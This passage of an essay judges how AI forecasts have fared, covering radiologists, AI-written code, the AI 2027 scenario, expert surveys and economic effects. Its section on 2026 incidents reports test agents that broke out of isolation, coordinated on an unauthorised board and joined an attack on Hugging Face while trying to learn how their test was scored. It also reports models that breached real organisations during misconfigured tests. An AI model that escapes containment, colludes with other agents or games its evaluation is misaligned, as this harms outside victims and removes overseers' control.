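Where forecasters do give probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. AI systems did it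 that July:

(0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

That is close to the worst possible score.

### Radiologists, code and agents

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the other scientists on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

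The number of radiologists kept growing. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 per cent after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, which suggests they were still in demand.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was plainly wrong, but the prediction is harder to judge because Hinton didn't say which tasks he meant. In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton admits that he focused too narrowly on analysing images and expected change too soon, but he maintains that the direction was right and that AI makes radiologists more efficient. His mistake did harm, since a doctor in training,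 writing in the New Republic, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. The prediction is also famous because it failed, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei made his best-known forecast, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* (2025) found that the industry was nowhere near 90 per cent after six months. The Information (2025) asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F, though a chatbot's grade is weak evidence. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) read the forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic, and still concluded that it had probably failed.

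Amodei's twelve-month prediction was much closer, at least for his own company. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said that AI had written all his code for two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's, according to Fortune (2026). *When AI builds itself*, a report Anthropic published that June, gave a lower figure of more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its products in May. The two figures may measure different things, but anyone who took Cherny's as official would have been misled. Neither measures AI's share of the work as a whole, since people still decide what to build and check the result.

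In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, and that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport (2026) judged in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this had not happened. Programmers had started to use agents heavily, but agents meant for everyday chores, such as booking hotels, had few regular users. Altman could also reply that he wrote "may", which is consistent with almost any outcome.

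Altman set no date for AGI in what he wrote. The idea that he had promised it for 2025 came from headlines such as TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025), which conflated his confidence about AGI with his hope for agents in 2025. Fortune reports that two weeks later he told excited followers to lower their expectations.

Anthropic has forecast that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027, a claim that will soon be easier to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for committing to a forecast, tries to define what would fulfil it, and puts the chance of that happening at about 6 per cent.

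### Claims that progress would stall

Sceptics' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In November 2024, after reports that OpenAI's next model was a smaller improvement than its predecessors had been, he wrote that large language models had reached the point of diminishing returns.

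Over the next year the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 per cent to about 41. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the best score rose from about 25 per cent to 73. Anyone who took Marcus to mean that AI would stop improving was badly misled.

His narrower claim was that companies could not keep improving AI simply by training larger models on more text, and there is some evidence for it. The *AI 2027* forecasters estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, although they were very unsure. Much of the improvement during that year came from other methods, such as training models to reason through problems step by step. The sceptics may therefore have been right that it was getting harder to make progress through larger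 training runs, but they were wrong to expect companies to rely on that method alone. Predicting a "wall" without giving a date or measure also lets a sceptic repeat the claim after every new model, much as a promoter can keep moving the date of AGI.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The most thorough check on a safety group's forecast is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), in which the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario. The group concluded that progress on the things it could measure was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

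For each prediction they estimate a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. OpenAI's valuation gives a simple illustration. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six:

2 ÷ 6 = 0.33

On that measure, actual progress was a third as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The worst miss among the benchmarks was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent.

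Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To its credit, the team preferred the less flattering approach of averaging by category, which gives 58 to 66 per cent depending on the method.

The pace can be turned into a new date. The scenario's superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the speed, that would take:

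32 ÷ 0.65 = 49 months

This gives a date of mid-2029. The team's estimate is about a year later because they expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

One result depends on which version of the forecast is graded. METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally shared, which titotal had criticised for not matching the model. Readers in 2025 saw the graph's faster curve, so 0.66 is the fairer score for what the team told the public.

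By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the rise may be because the team dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench. It also dropped some predictions about computing power, which may have lowered the estimate.

The prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research got the lowest score in the grading. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the team said this was mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, when they made the forecast.

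The written predictions are easier to grade generously. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs, and the team found little sign of this but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct. The team admits other, clearer misses. They expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the gap looked like two months at most. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which it apparently hasn't done. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* raised the deeper objection that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safely aligned until something goes wrong.

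The measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were too fast but far from fantasy. Its most famous claims, that AI will take over its own development and might then kill nearly everyone, are not due yet, and a forecast that is nearly right about its first year can still be completely wrong about its third. The forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median for full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasters publish each change with their reasons, so outsiders can at least see when a date has slipped.

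### What larger groups expected

Famous forecasts are a biased sample because people remember the extraordinary ones. Surveys avoid this bias by scoring every answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, analysed predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about the end of that year. Most respondents came through the newsletter and X account of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Three-quarters of them thought that if machines could outdo people at every task, the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be more than 10 per cent. If safety advocates inflate expectations, this group's predictions should have been too high.

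| What they forecast | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
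| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were too high on only one benchmark, and they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated revenue figure. Epoch AI estimates that even with the right figure, the growth rates they expected would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion at most. They did clearly overestimate how much other people would worry.

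It is hard to accuse this group of exaggerating what AI was about to do. But most of them were junior and few were famous, so the survey doesn't rule out that some prominent advocates exaggerated. It also covers only one year, which was a good one for AI.

Experts with more conventional views did worse, mostly because they expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the 2022 tournament that included the Olympiad question. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers that question and three AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

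Even forecasters inside the safety movement have made this mistake. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published an influential estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. Scott Alexander later found, in a passage quoted under the AI 2027 grading, that Cotra had been about right on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would add roughly 30 per cent a year to what a given amount of computing could do, when the real figure was closer to 200 per cent.

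In a later case, experts underestimated progress on a single benchmark. At the end of 2025 the institute asked its expert panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, about five years earlier than the experts had expected.

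A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, so the new model added only two to those AI had already solved. With so few problems, the margin of error is very large. A model that could solve 14 per cent of such problems in the long run would average about two out of 15, and would occasionally get five by luck. The experts' forecast of the score was wrong, but the test is too small to show how far they had misjudged AI's ability.

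The same pattern appeared on a larger set of tasks. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

These experts don't expect AGI soon. Most think it will probably come this century, and if it does, their median date is 2050. Their definition is demanding, since the system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. They may be underestimating the pace of progress toward AGI, as they did with benchmarks, or they may have noticed that benchmarks are easier than jobs. The wording of the questions also matters. In a discussion of titotal's criticism of one question,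 a commenter argued that the question's baseline scenario was already so optimistic that the answers were hard to interpret.

The researchers also compared each participant's accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions, which ranged from AI to weapons and clean energy, with his or her estimates of catastrophic risk. The correlations were close to zero, so short-term accuracy didn't help identify whose fears to trust. The record above is therefore evidence against the charge that safety advocates exaggerate what AI can do, but it doesn't establish that they are right about extinction.

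### Adoption, profits and output

An AI system can pass a test without making anyone richer, so economic claims need to be judged separately from claims about capability. The companies that sell AI have done better than most forecasters expected, but their customers have had less impressive results.

Adoption is rising. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among American businesses of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to census figures cited in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

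But the share of companies in McKinsey's survey that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it stands to gain from the news that many companies have bought the technology and don't know how to profit from it. The figures are also managers' own reports. Profits from AI could have grown at the companies that already had some, but a flat share doesn't support the idea that the benefits are spreading as fast as the software.

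The best recent evidence on output comes from programming, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent and downloads didn't rise to match.

This needn't mean that the coding gains were fake. Suppose that a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 35 go into writing code, and that AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast:

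65 + (35 ÷ 2.8) = 77.5 hours

The team can now make 29 per cent more releases (100 ÷ 77.5 = 1.29). The 35 hours was invented to fit the result, but the example shows how a huge gain in one step can become a modest gain overall. Testing, design and deciding what customers want take as long as before. The flat downloads suggest that people may not want much more software, which would be another limit.

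Workers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment by METR, experienced programmers expected AI tools from early 2025 to save them 24 per cent of their time, but they took 19 per cent longer. Those tools are now old, and a later METR study, cited by the AI Futures Project, found a speed-up of between 4 and 20 per cent. METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. They have better models than the people METR studied, but also more incentive to think highly of AI.

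The evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement of workers, but they did find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with a year's experience or less make up 7 per cent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15 per cent in 2023. Some members of its panel blamed AI, and others the wider economy. Amodei warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear, and the period he gave has several years left. Hinton's early warning about radiologists has already proved wrong, though perhaps only because their job involves more than interpreting images.

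So forecasts of capability and forecasts of economic effects generally erred in different directions. Experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and even enthusiasts underestimated how much revenue its makers would earn. Company leaders, however, expected AI to change other people's work sooner than it did. The revenue is hard to interpret. Customers must think they are getting something for their money, and they may be right if the benefits come later or don't appear in profits. But they may also be buying because they fear falling behind, in which case hype would partly explain the high sales.

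The promise that AI will transform every office by next year can be overhyped even if the claim that models would soon be able to find flaws in software is not. Warnings about dangerous abilities depend mainly on claims about what models can do, so they can be correct even if the average company doesn't profit from AI.

### The warnings and the incidents of 2026

Jones wrote in October 2026 that people in the industry had spent years predicting mass job losses, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that none of it had happened. He is right about mass job losses and catastrophe, but the events of that summer make his claim about loss of control too strong.

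The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

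Anthropic reported its own cases on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations since April during wrongly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience, because a model told to attack a practice target may hit a real one if the test is badly set up. They are still evidence that the models could do real damage and that their developers could lose track of them.

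The Hugging Face attack confirmed several of safety researchers' warnings. AI agents pursuing a narrow goal took steps that nobody had asked for and that broke the test's rules. They cooperated on a large scale, and the people running them did not notice in time. Ten years earlier, many critics would have called this science fiction. Safety advocates sometimes expected too little trouble. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological danger to "high" in 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok then started calling itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly provoked it.

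The attack does not show that AI will cause human extinction. The agents were trying to understand a scoring system, and OpenAI contained them once it found out. To cause extinction, AI systems would also have to pursue a harmful aim over a long period, be impossible for people to shut down, and have the means to kill or permanently overpower everyone. Evidence for the first steps makes the later ones somewhat more believable, but each still needs its own evidence.

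How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if AI were controllable. Take a person who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that people will eventually lose control of AI for good, which is odds of 5 to 95. Suppose she thinks that an incident like this was three times as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in one that isn't. Her odds become 15 to 95:

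15 ÷ (15 + 95) = 0.14, or 14 per cent

Richard Seymour, who argued that OpenAI's agents did what the company had set them up to do, would consider the attack about equally likely in both worlds. That makes the ratio one, so the estimate stays at 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the same event strengthened one side's fears without changing the other side's view. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to find out how often agents do such things when their developers have been careful.

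### Does it matter whether AI works?

Another objection is that all this scoring addresses the wrong question. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue that calling AI "hype" is a technical claim that it can't do what its promoters promise, but AI can hurt people even when it works badly. They say the charge that "doomerism" is advertising also misses this.

Their main economic example is wages. A company can benefit from an AI system that is worse than its staff if the savings outweigh the loss of quality, as with fast fashion or flat-pack furniture. The threat of replacement may keep wages down even if nobody is replaced. They also argue that mistakes can serve a purpose. When the American government uses AI to search foreign students' posts for reasons to cancel their visas, errors make everyone afraid of being next, which helps if the aim is to silence people.

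The argument about wages is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a translator earns $60,000 a year and produces work worth $80,000 to her employer, who keeps $20,000. An AI system costs $20,000 and produces worse work, worth only $50,000, so the employer would keep $30,000. To keep her job, the translator would have to accept:

$80,000 − $30,000 = $50,000

She loses $10,000 a year to a system that is honestly described and does the work worse than she does. Showing that it makes mistakes would not help her, because her employer already knows that it does.

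Blix and Glimmer say that there is plenty of hype, that correcting false claims is important, and that most critics who use the word understand the politics. They admit they don't have a better word. Their essay has no wage data, so it explains how AI could depress pay without showing how much it has. The figures on young workers are consistent with their account but measure employment, not pay.

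The reply is that the threat depends on what the employer believes. If a salesman convinces the translator's employer that the AI's work is worth $60,000, the employer expects to keep $40,000, and the translator must accept $40,000 to compete. The exaggeration has cost her another $10,000, and a critic who exposes it could get that money back for her. Hidde's *How to avoid that your post about AI helps the hype* doesn't respond to Blix and Glimmer, but it gives a real example of how employers' beliefs affect workers. In April 2025 the head of the software company Shopify told teams that they must show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more staff. Hidde objects that predicted savings are only marketing until someone has tested them. At a company with a rule like Shopify's, a good test could decide whether somebody gets hired.
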